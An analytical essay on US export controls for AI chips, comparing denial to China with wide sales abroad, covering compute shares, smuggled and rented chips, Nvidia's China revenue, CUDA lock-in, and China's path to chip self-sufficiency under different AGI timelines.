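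Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, has argued that democracies can have a commanding lead by 2028 if governments tighten controls on compute, stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models and speed up adoption at home. The compute controls could take effect by then, but with little time to spare, because a chip denied to China in January 2027 affects new Chinese models in 2028 at the earliest, and possibly not until 2029.

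### Compute under the controls

China has much less compute than the United States. Epoch AI estimated each country's total mainly from customs records, using the fact that nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the United States has obtained 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips but about 10% of the computing power, so its average chip was a little over half as powerful as the world average.

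These figures imply an American advantage of seven or eight to one, which fits other estimates. Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, gives roughly seven to one, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives nine to one. This agreement may be weak evidence, since analysts in this field often rely on the same few data sets.

Individual sites show a similar difference. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest by AI capacity. Cottier and Bye estimate that the campus has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing and about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect it to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least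 2028.

American rules affect the quality of China's chips as well as the number. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate that the best unrestricted chip was 23.6 times as fast as the best one that controlled countries could buy, and that a recent loosening of US policy cut this ratio to 3.54. They also find that the speed of Nvidia's chips on 16-bit numbers doubles every 1.43 years, so the loosening reduced the gap from about six and a half years of progress to about two and a half. If the limit stays where it is while Nvidia's chips keep improving at that pace, the speed ratio will double about every 17 months.

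Parrack argues that the compute advantage will matter more as AI improves. Cotra's square-root rule for research output shows why. If both sides have equally many human researchers, the side with nine times the compute produces three times the output. If AI does the researchers' work, that side also has nine times the labour, so it produces nine times the output. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) treats this kind of self-improvement as central to the debate about controls.

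National totals can be misleading, though, because no single American developer has all the American chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5–10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. It expected China to be only three to six months behind despite a fivefold American advantage in compute, since the lead depends on how much compute goes into one project. By those figures, if China pooled its tenth of the world's compute, it would have about as much as a leading American company. Parrack lists this among the ways the argument from compute could fail.

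### The gap between models

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of each major model with downloadable weights on one benchmark index and found the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

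Other methods give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an average lag of about four months on Epoch AI's index and 4.4 months in Mozilla's analysis of METR's time horizons. Both figures compare open models with closed ones rather than China with the United States. Wang writes that American laboratories lead by six to nine months. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the real gap could be longer or shorter.

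Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of tests, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. A lag measured in months also doesn't show changes in the speed of progress. If frontier models improve twice as fast as they did a year ago, as METR found for Anthropic's, then a three-month lag today is as large a difference in ability as a six-month lag was then.

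The gap between American and Chinese models does not show what controls have achieved, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been with free access to American chips. Opponents of controls say that a three-month lag proves they have failed, and supporters say that China would have overtaken the United States without them, but neither conclusion follows from the gap.

Shortages of money and talent, as well as chips, may explain why Chinese developers lag. Brookings blames limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Wang adds that American laboratories earn far more revenue and use it to attract talented engineers, many of them from China. The shortages of money and talent also depend partly on the controls. Alibaba might spend more if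 it could buy better chips, and Wang says that access to compute helps draw Chinese researchers to America.

Other factors make the gap shorter than China's shortage of compute would suggest. Following a leader is easier than leading, and Chinese laboratories have trained models on the outputs of better ones, a technique called distillation. The best open-weight model from an American company, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi. Export controls don't restrict Amazon's purchases at home, so something other than access to chips must explain at least some of the differences between developers.

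RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year. It also argued that America's larger advantage is its total compute, which model comparisons don't capture. The prediction has not held up well, but the argument about compute is still persuasive, because a country whose models are three months behind on a benchmark can be years behind in how many copies it can run.

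Chinese developers' statements about shortages are more direct evidence that the controls are constraining them. DeepSeek's chief executive has named the controls as the company's biggest barrier. This is fairly credible because DeepSeek wants the controls lifted, and saying that they hurt encourages Washington to keep them. DeepSeek also spent much of 2025 trying and failing to train a model on Huawei's chips. Such evidence can show that chips are scarce in China, but not how many months of delay the scarcity has caused.

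Late 2026 may provide a better test. In November, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), American companies and officials moved at the same time against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, the three sources that had kept Chinese laboratories close to American ones. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap may grow to nine months. Because all three sources are closing together, it will be hard to tell which one caused a wider gap, though the timing will help a little. If Chinese models fall behind within weeks, the loss of American models' outputs is a likelier cause than the loss of training chips, which should show mainly from late 2027.

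### Smuggled and rented chips

Despite US export controls, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026). The figure is based on data from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the production and destination of AI chips. It excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules, and is about five times the capacity that Cottier and Bye estimate for Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia.

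Only subscribers can buy the full data from SemiAnalysis, so outsiders can't check most of the estimate, but trade statistics give it some support. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending. Part of the discrepancy is innocent, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them, and the customs category also covers ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. Nanos and colleagues infer from the high average price that many of the goods are AI systems, and they put the value at $11 billion or more in 2026. They call the public statistics infallible, which is too strong, because an average price can't show how many of the servers contained restricted chips.

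Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries, which was generally legal until the Commerce Department restricted remote access in November 2026 (Kurland, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, 2026). *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) puts the rented total at the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast was published a month before the restriction and is now probably too high.

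Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Licensed sales add much less. Grunewald thinks only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US government allowed such sales in December 2025. Even if each H200 needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and other equipment, twice what the chip itself draws, together they need less than 60 megawatts, under a twentieth of SemiAnalysis's figure for restricted chips.

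This leakage also makes the compute totals less certain. Taiwan's export records show where a chip first went, but not necessarily where it ended up or who uses it. If Epoch's 10% figure for China left out all the smuggled and rented chips, the true share would be nearly 20%, and the American advantage would fall from about sevenfold to about fourfold.

The share of denial's benefit lost to leakage depends on how much compute China would have bought in an open market. Suppose China now has 10% of the world's compute and half of that leaked through the controls, so perfect enforcement would have left it with 5%. If China would have had 25% without controls, perfect enforcement would have removed 20 percentage points and actual enforcement removed 15, so leakage eliminated a quarter of the benefit. If China would have had only 15%, leakage eliminated half of it. Nobody knows what China's share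 would have been, but the large difference in investment between American and Chinese companies is a reason not to assume it would have been very high.

Leaked chips are also expensive. In *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Downing (2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips surged to $2.8 million in November 2026. China's two other sources of Nvidia computing power, chips rented abroad and cards that comply with US rules, were both running short. The surge suggests that enforcement has begun to hurt Chinese developers, but we can infer little from it about the previous four years, when they seem to have found chips more easily.

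The United States loses less when Chinese laboratories rent chips abroad than when they use smuggled ones. Patel and colleagues argue that with renting, American companies earn the profits, and the US government can monitor the laboratories and cut them off almost instantly. Renting also slightly reduces China's motive to use its own chips. This argument is good if AGI is far away, but if AGI is close, a cut-off may come too late, because it can stop the next training run but can't take back a finished model.

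### Fewer chips for American buyers

Supporters of denial also argue that if factories can't make enough chips for everyone, each chip sold to China is one fewer for an American company. This argument doesn't depend on harming China. The US government accepted it when it made H200 sales conditional on not delaying American orders.

The argument depends on supply being fixed. It nearly is over a year or so, because factories, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory all take time to expand. American demand has also been enormous. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in one year. The argument is much weaker over five years, because Chinese orders would help pay for new factories, and the extra chips could be sold to anyone.

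The effect on American developers also depends on the chip. The H200 is an older design, and they prefer newer ones. Selling it to China harms them only if it takes up production lines, packaging or memory that chipmakers could otherwise use for the chips they want. Licensed sales, at about 40,000 chips in nearly a year, have been too small to matter much either way. Sales on the scale that the strongest advocates of diffusion want would matter more.

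Even then, the loss to American buyers would be the smaller part of the effect. Suppose the United States gets 78% of the world's new compute and China gets 10%, and sales then give China chips equal to another 5% of that total. If all of those chips would otherwise have gone to American buyers, the ratio of American to Chinese compute falls from 7.8 to 4.9. If they all come from extra production, it falls to 5.2. Nearly all of the change comes from China having more chips, so the supply argument adds only a little to the case for denial, and mostly early on, before chipmakers can expand production.

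## What does selling American chips widely achieve, and how soon?

Selling chips widely earns money within months, but most of the national advantage that supporters of diffusion hope for takes five years or more to build. Diffusion is therefore most valuable if AGI arrives after 2035 and least valuable if it arrives before 2030.

Supporters expect market share to help the United States in four ways. Foreign revenue pays for research, foreign developers get used to American software, American designs become the standard, and foreign governments come to depend on American supply. For sales that begin in January 2027, the delays are roughly these:

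| Mechanism | First noticeable effect | Large effect | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue for research | About 2030 | After 2032 | Chipmakers have extra chips to sell and need the money |
| Software lock-in | 2028–2029 | 2030s | Switching stays expensive |
| Influence over standards | About 2030 | Mid-2030s | A rival could otherwise export in volume |
| Leverage over buyers | At signing | 2028–2029 | Buyers have no good alternative |

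These dates are estimates, and any of them could be wrong by a couple of years.

### Revenue for research

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* argues that the country whose firms win foreign markets earns revenue to reinvest in better algorithms and more computing infrastructure. Designing a new chip and bringing it to market takes about three years, so profits from 2027 would improve the chips of 2030.

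There may also be little extra profit at first. A company that can sell everything it makes gains almost nothing from another customer, and Nvidia (2025) said its chips for cloud companies were sold out. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing, Nvidia expects $130 billion in revenue next quarter, none of it from data-centre computing in China. Its commitments to suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, so it is already paying for a large expansion without Chinese orders. Huang thinks that chipmakers can remove any bottleneck within two or three years. If so, sales to China could start adding substantial revenue around 2029.

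Even then, Nvidia would probably spend little of the extra revenue on research. In the year to October 2026, its quarterly revenue rose by $58.8 billion, while its quarterly operating expenses, which include research, rose by $3.4 billion, or about six cents for each extra dollar of revenue. At the same rate, $20 billion a year from China would raise its operating expenses by about 3%. It also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in that quarter, three times its operating expenses, so it does not seem short of research money. The revenue argument is stronger for less profitable firms that could put more of each extra dollar into new designs.

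### Lock-in and standards

Most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Switching to another company's chips means rewriting and retuning some of that software, which takes skilled engineers and time. In April 2026, Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this makes computing unlike the car market, where customers can easily change brands. He compared CUDA to x86 and ARM, two processor designs that have lasted for decades because so much software depends on them. On this view, leaving China means losing half the world's AI developers.

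Dwarkesh Patel replied that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years without locking anyone in. American laboratories already switch between chips. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on Nvidia, Amazon and Google hardware. Huang answered that switching takes a lot of work.

Both are partly right, because switching to a rival's chips costs about the same however many chips a customer buys. If switching costs $200 million and cuts the computing bill by 10%, a laboratory that spends $10 billion a year on computing recovers the cost in about ten weeks, while a company that spends $100 million a year needs twenty years. Lock-in is therefore much stronger for small customers than for the large developers who are most likely to build AGI.

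Lock-in may also weaken as AI gets better at programming. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, expects AI to do much of the work of moving software between chips. Mowshowitz owns Nvidia shares, so this argument runs against his financial interest. If he is right, lock-in will be weakest where AI progresses fastest, and precedents like x86 are a poor guide to how long lock-in will last.

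Huang's argument about standards concerns customers outside China. He predicted that Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia chips will tune their models for Huawei's. Because many of these models are free to download, he expected them to spread to India, Africa and the Middle East, where customers would then buy the hardware that runs them best. Dwarkesh Patel doubted the last step, since those customers would have to choose chips made with an old manufacturing process over much newer American ones. Huang replied that design and software now matter more than the manufacturing process.

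Huawei has few chips to export, which makes Huang's scenario less plausible for the next few years. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* judged that Huawei and other Chinese firms could not replace Nvidia in third countries in the short term. The scenario is much more plausible for 2035, if Chinese factories have caught up by then.

### Leverage over buyers

Before a chip leaves the country, the United States can use its leverage to attach conditions to the sale. Afterwards, it can threaten to stop supplying more chips, and a buyer that has built its economy around them has more to lose. If the world's AI compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a country that has 3% of the total and receives no new chips will have 0.9% after one year and less than 0.3% after two.

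A cut-off is a serious threat over several years but a weak one over several months, because chips already delivered keep working. The threat also weakens each time Washington uses it, since other customers then have a reason to find a second supplier. CSIS raised this concern about the AI Diffusion Rule. It expected NATO allies such as Poland and the Baltic states to resent their limits bitterly, but it worried more about how the restricted countries would adapt in the long run.

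### Nvidia's record in China

In the financial year that ended in January 2022, the last before the controls, Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong was $7.1 billion, 26% of its total. Three years later it had grown to $17.1 billion, mainly because Nvidia designed weaker chips that complied with the controls. The region's share of total revenue fell to 13% because sales elsewhere grew even faster. These figures include products such as gaming cards as well as AI chips.

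In April 2025, the US government restricted the compliant chips too. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reported that Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips to China were essentially nil by that autumn. Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips fell from 95% to zero. These figures cover only direct sales, and Chinese companies have continued to use many smuggled and rented Nvidia chips.

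In May 2025, ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* argued that losing the whole Chinese market would do more harm than the problem export controls are meant to solve, although it accepted a ban on sales to the Chinese military. Nvidia's finances have not obviously suffered since then. Its revenue doubled in the year to October 2026 with almost no Chinese data-centre sales. If China had still supplied 13% of its revenue on top of its other sales, revenue in the latest quarter would have been about $17 billion higher, provided Nvidia had enough chips to sell. A more serious long-term harm would be a Chinese rival that grew strong in a protected home market, and quarterly results can't yet show whether that is happening.

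### The satellite precedent

Supporters of diffusion often cite commercial satellites as an American industry damaged by export controls. In 1999, the United States began licensing communications satellites as munitions, after American companies shared technical information with China while investigating failed rocket launches. Foreign buyers then faced long delays and uncertain approvals. The European manufacturer Alcatel responded by selling satellites without American parts, so China could buy the satellites and launch them on its own rockets.

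The aerospace industry often says that the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from 73% in 1995 to about 25% in 2005. The controls probably caused some of this, since without them few buyers would have had a reason to prefer a satellite advertised as free of American parts. But the comparison starts four years before the rules changed. The telecommunications crash of 2001 also cut orders sharply, and when the market is only a few dozen large satellites a year, a few contracts can greatly change a country's share. European manufacturers also benefited from government support and, for the first few years, from a weak euro.

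The satellite precedent is a better warning about the 2030s than about the next three years. Satellite buyers could immediately turn to European firms with comparable products, whereas Huawei's output is still far below Nvidia's. The damage to American satellite makers also took several years to appear.

Huang cites telecommunications equipment as another precedent and blames policy for driving American manufacturers out of the world market. The same crash and some poor business decisions also contributed heavily, so the precedent is weak evidence about export controls.

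### General-purpose technologies and national power

The historical argument for diffusion is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have many uses, keep improving and need other inventions to reach their potential. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) argues that these technologies shift military power slowly, through many small applications and higher productivity in industry. Factories did not get the full benefit of electricity until the 1920s, after owners had rearranged them around individual motors. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to do so fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

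Ding and Dafoe then ask why some armed forces gained more from electricity than others. The Russian military adopted electric mines and radio jamming early, and it funded research and training. But Russia had a weak electrical industry and few skilled workers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and poor communications contributed to a defeat in which the Germans took 100,000 prisoners. Britain, with a much stronger electrical industry, read German codes and tracked German ships by radio.

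To test whether Russia was simply backward in general, Ding and Dafoe also compared the two countries' submarines. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in this narrower technology, which needs a smaller group of specialists. The check is clever, but it is still one case, and they warn that AI differs from electricity in important ways, such as its ability to act autonomously.

Ding's *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* (2024) makes a similar argument about economic power, disputing the usual view that countries rise by monopolising innovation in new industries. Japan, for example, led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread through more of the economy. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) applies the idea to the current race, which it argues depends increasingly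 on how well societies use AI.

This history supports wide use of AI at home much better than it supports selling chips abroad. If countries gain power by adopting a technology broadly, then selling China the chips to do so helps it gain power. Over a long timeline, the argument could even favour denial. Supporters of exports also have to argue that foreign sales strengthen American industry, which depends on the mechanisms above.

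One detail from Russia supports the idea that exports create leverage. Russian industry relied on foreign suppliers for high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, and it couldn't make its own when the war cut off imports. A country that runs its economy on American chips could be similarly vulnerable to a cutoff.

### A foreign model on American chips

Suppose a Chinese company uses Nvidia chips to build an AI that finds security flaws in American software before anyone in the United States does. Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang how it would help that the chips were American. Huang agreed that this would be bad and said the United States should stay ahead and talk to Chinese researchers about which uses to rule out. This answer is weak because selling the chips makes staying ahead harder, and Huang offered no way to check that China would keep such an agreement.

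Mowshowitz argues that the same objection applies even if AI remains an ordinary technology. A Chinese model on Nvidia chips would run on Chinese electricity and serve Chinese applications, and most of the economic value would go to its users. Huang accepts part of this. He told Dwarkesh Patel that applications are the most important layer of the AI industry and that whoever uses AI most will benefit most.

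The objection is weaker in third countries. A bank in Brazil can download a Chinese model whatever the United States does. If the bank runs it on Nvidia chips rather than Huawei chips, an American company earns the profit and Washington keeps some influence over future supply. Market share is therefore a better reason to sell to Brazil than to China, where each sale also gives Chinese developers more compute.

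### The Brookings argument

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) ties the case for selling chips to China to AI timelines. It starts from Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman's point that the right policy depends on whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or plateau. Sullivan, a former national security adviser, and Feldman both support strict controls. If superintelligence is near and requires chips that only the United States has, delaying China by a few years could give America a permanent advantage. If it is not near, controls achieve much less. They also shut American suppliers out of the top end of a huge market and leave it to Chinese chipmakers.

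Brookings judged that improving models by making them larger had "hit a wall", and that future progress would come from useful applications. It concluded that licensing H200 sales to China was a step in the right direction. The terms included a 25% fee and capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

The premise that progress had stalled was wrong. Less than two months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system designed for security. METR's later findings also show progress speeding up. Superintelligence could still be far away, but the supposed plateau is not evidence that it is.

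Someone who rejects the premise but expects slow progress for other reasons could still accept the conditional claim that the United States should loosen controls if superintelligence isn't imminent. The claim's main weakness is that "not imminent" is too broad. AGI in 2032 would not be imminent today, but by the rough calculation in the previous section, denial that began in 2027 would still remove a third to a half of the compute behind China's models by 2032. The claim holds only if AGI arrives after China can supply most of its own chips, which is a much stronger condition.

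Brookings also uses superintelligence as its threshold, but AGI would come earlier and could itself change the balance of power. Although Mythos was far from superintelligent, its ability to find security flaws was a serious matter for governments.

Two of the reasons Brookings gives for selling are also in some tension. It points out that the Chinese company Zhipu built a strong coding model, GLM-5, entirely on Chinese chips, which suggests that controls don't work well. But if Chinese chips are that good, American companies are losing a smaller market than Brookings implies. Dwarkesh Patel put a similar problem to Huang, who answered that customers take what they can get and would return to Nvidia if they could, because its chips are better. His answer resolves the tension, but it also means that sales would give China more capable AI.

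### Data centres in third countries

Selling chips to third countries avoids supplying China directly but creates other risks, including the theft of model weights. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. To run the model in a foreign data centre, an American company has to keep a copy of the weights there. Encryption protects them in storage, and newer chips can protect them during use, but a government that controls the building can pressure the staff or take its time tampering with the hardware. Companies could reduce the risk by keeping their best models in the United States and serving foreign customers over the internet, but this would disappoint governments that want AI under their own control.

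A host government could also seize the data centre and immediately run any model whose weights it had copied. Nvidia could respond by withholding spare parts and software updates, and the site would slowly deteriorate. The threat of this is a good deterrent if AGI is ten years away but a poor one if it is a year away, because the host would then need the chips only for a short time.

A host with enough chips might also train frontier models of its own. A Gulf state that acquired 5% of the world's advanced compute and put it all into one project would match the low end of the AI Futures Project's estimate for OpenAI. That would especially worry advocates of control who, for safety reasons, want few powers in the race.

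Despite these risks, foreign data centres offer one benefit that can arrive early. Huang describes the United States as short of energy. An American company that can't get enough electricity at home could put its chips in a country with spare power and use them as soon as the site opened. This helps the United States even if AGI arrives soon, provided that the company controls the chips and the United States can trust the host country. Norway would be a much safer host than a state that might one day sell China access to the chips.

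## How would China respond to each policy?

China would keep building its own AI chip industry under either policy. Denial probably brings self-sufficiency somewhat closer, mainly because it gives Chinese companies a reason to buy and improve Chinese chips. Sales would delay self-sufficiency only if the Chinese government let in enough American chips to take customers from Chinese makers, and in 2026 it let in very few. China can also respond outside the chip industry, most quickly by withholding minerals that American factories need. That takes weeks, so it matters regardless of when AGI arrives.

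### The claim about self-sufficiency

Critics of denial who expect AGI late usually argue that denial hastens China's self-sufficiency and that sales delay it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* supports the first claim, arguing that controls could speed up China's technological independence if transformative AI is a decade or more away.

Denial could have sped up Chinese chipmaking even if renewed sales would not slow it down, because a company that has lost its supplier once has reason to prepare for losing it again. The two effects therefore need separate evidence. The effect of denial also depends on what the United States withholds, since withholding chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, but withholding chipmaking equipment limits what they can make.

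If China reached self-sufficiency early and made all its own chips in 2036, that alone would not leave it better supplied than if it could buy as many as it liked from Nvidia. But American companies would lose revenue from China, Huawei could compete with them abroad, and Washington could no longer threaten to cut China off.

Losing that threat may matter less than it seems. Suppose sales postpone China's self-sufficiency from the end of 2035 to the end of 2039, and the United States cuts China off in January 2036, two years before AGI. Under the assumptions used earlier to calculate denial's benefit, the cut-off would remove only about 7% of the compute behind China's models by the time AGI arrived, because Chinese factories could already replace most of the missing chips. An earlier cut-off would remove more, but Washington would have to recognise several years ahead that AGI was coming.

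### How many AI chips China makes

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Part of the difference comes from a stockpile. TSMC had made more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, for a company that secretly passed them to Huawei. Huawei could assemble chips from these without new silicon from Chinese factories, so its sales in 2025 overstate what China could produce.

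In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations compared Huawei's published plans with Nvidia's and estimated that Huawei would make 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These estimates used fairly generous assumptions about Huawei's production. Somala and Bye's later estimate of 4% matches McGuire's figure for 2026.

Huawei now expects to release its Ascend 960DT chip in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and a new generation every year through 2029, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026). By the specifications Huawei gave in 2025, the Ascend 960 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, roughly the same as the H200, which Nvidia began shipping in 2024. Huawei's best chip would then be about three years behind Nvidia's. Huawei partly makes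 up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. One of its 2025 systems had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's equivalent but used about four times as much electricity. This approach is reasonable because China has plenty of electricity, but it requires even more chips.

Huawei admitted at its September conference that it could not make enough Ascend chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). An early launch date is therefore a poor guide to how many chips Chinese developers will get.

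High-bandwidth memory is one of the bottlenecks for Chinese AI chips. It is made by stacking ordinary memory chips and wiring them together vertically, which is difficult to do reliably. SemiAnalysis expected in 2025 that the Chinese company CXMT could make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for about 250,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, which need eight stacks each. Even this now looks optimistic. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese memory maker was yet producing high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei was shipping high-bandwidth memory of its own without naming the source. Outsiders can't tell whether it came from an old stockpile, in which case Huawei's output could soon fall, or from a new factory, which could let output grow quickly.

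Market share is a misleading measure of China's progress. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast by analysts, and Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, describes the same trend. Huawei's Eric Xu says that Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). But if Chinese companies wanted 100 chips and could get only 30, 27 of them Chinese, Chinese makers would have 90% of the market while meeting 27% of demand.

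### When China might catch up

China could become self-sufficient well before it matched Nvidia, because it only has to meet its own demand. Suppose that China wants a fifth as much computing power as Nvidia sells, which is five times what Huawei makes now. To meet that demand in n years, Chinese output must outgrow it by a factor of

5^(1/n)

a year. Starting from the end of 2026, Chinese output would have to grow about 50% a year faster than demand to get there by the end of 2030, or 20% a year faster to get there by the end of 2035. The second target seems achievable for a country that spends heavily on chips. The first would be a sharp break from McGuire's forecast, in which Huawei falls further behind Nvidia.

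ASML has never been able to sell China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so SMIC uses older machines and prints each layer several times. SMIC used this method to make the processor for Huawei's 2023 phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a process comparable to TSMC's from 2018. But the extra steps take up machine time and cause more defects, so each factory produces fewer good chips.

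In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Mass production would come later. ASML delivered its first EUV test machines in 2006, and chipmakers began using EUV in volume around 2019. If China took as long after its prototype, it would reach volume production around 2038. It will probably be quicker, since Chinese engineers know that the approach works and some of them used to work for ASML. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in 2024 that the ban on EUV sales would leave China 10 to 15 years behind. ASML sells to China and would like fewer restrictions, so it has some reason to play down the Chinese threat.

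These dates fit the range of 2035 to 2039 used earlier for self-sufficiency, but the uncertainty is wider. China might meet its needs with older machines and enough electricity by 2032, or its demand for compute might grow so fast that China still needs imports in the 2040s.

Equipment controls probably do more than any other measure to delay China's self-sufficiency in advanced chips, but they also encourage China to develop its own chipmaking machines. Chinese factories can also stock up before new restrictions take effect. In 2023, 29% of ASML's sales went to China, and factories there can use those machines for many years. American equipment makers warned in 2022 of a "death spiral", but the International Center for Law & Economics points to research suggesting that the first two years of controls were very good for their business.

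### Has denial sped up Chinese chipmaking?

China wanted its own chip industry long before the October 2022 controls. The government created a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014. A year later, its industrial plan *Made in China 2025* set a target of 70% domestic supply for important components and materials. The government added a second chip fund of about 204 billion yuan in 2019 and a third of 344 billion yuan in 2024. The second fund was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second, so spending was already rising before the controls and rose somewhat faster afterwards. This comparison is hard to interpret because the second fund may also have been a response to American pressure. The United States had cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE in 2018 and restricted Huawei in 2019.

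Before the controls, however, the money had achieved less than the government hoped. Factories in China met only about a sixth of Chinese demand for chips in 2021, and more than half of that output came from foreign-owned factories. Chinese AI developers had little reason to use a worse domestic chip when they could buy Nvidia's, but denial gave them one. DeepSeek lost time when it tried and failed to train a model on Huawei chips, but attempts like this also help Huawei find and fix faults in its software. Denial has therefore probably sped up China's progress on software and brought Huawei customers it would have struggled to win.

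It has probably done less for production. A company that can't fill its orders doesn't make more chips just because more people want them. Scarcity lets Huawei charge higher prices and spend the profit on factories, but a Chinese government determined to be self-sufficient could pay for those factories anyway, and chipmaking machines and memory are harder to get than money. An acceleration of a year or two is therefore more plausible than one of ten years, though nobody has a good way to measure it.

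Chinese developers have also responded to denial by using chips more efficiently. Chatham House argues that they are adapting to hardware limits, and attributes DeepSeek's cheap and highly competitive models to better memory management and synthetic data. This response takes only months, so it weakens denial even if AGI arrives soon. But having more chips is still an advantage, because American developers can adopt the methods DeepSeek publishes and use them on far larger clusters.

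### Would sales slow it down?

Washington has twice offered China chips that Beijing then kept most companies from buying. The first was the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, when the US government blocked their sale to China. The government lifted the block in July, and Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese regulators soon summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks and discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended that October, around 1% of the earlier figure.

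Beijing was a little more willing to accept the H200, a much better chip. In July 2026, it planned to let leading AI companies buy a limited number, possibly under 200,000 in total, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, partly so that the government could protect domestic chipmakers. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted temporary relief from a shortage of training compute and still aimed for self-sufficiency.

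*Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200 chips by August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the United States is understood to have licensed up to 100,000 for each company, with most required to stay outside mainland China. Washington had approved ten buyers, so its licences may have covered as many as a million chips. Only about 40,000 seem to have entered the mainland.

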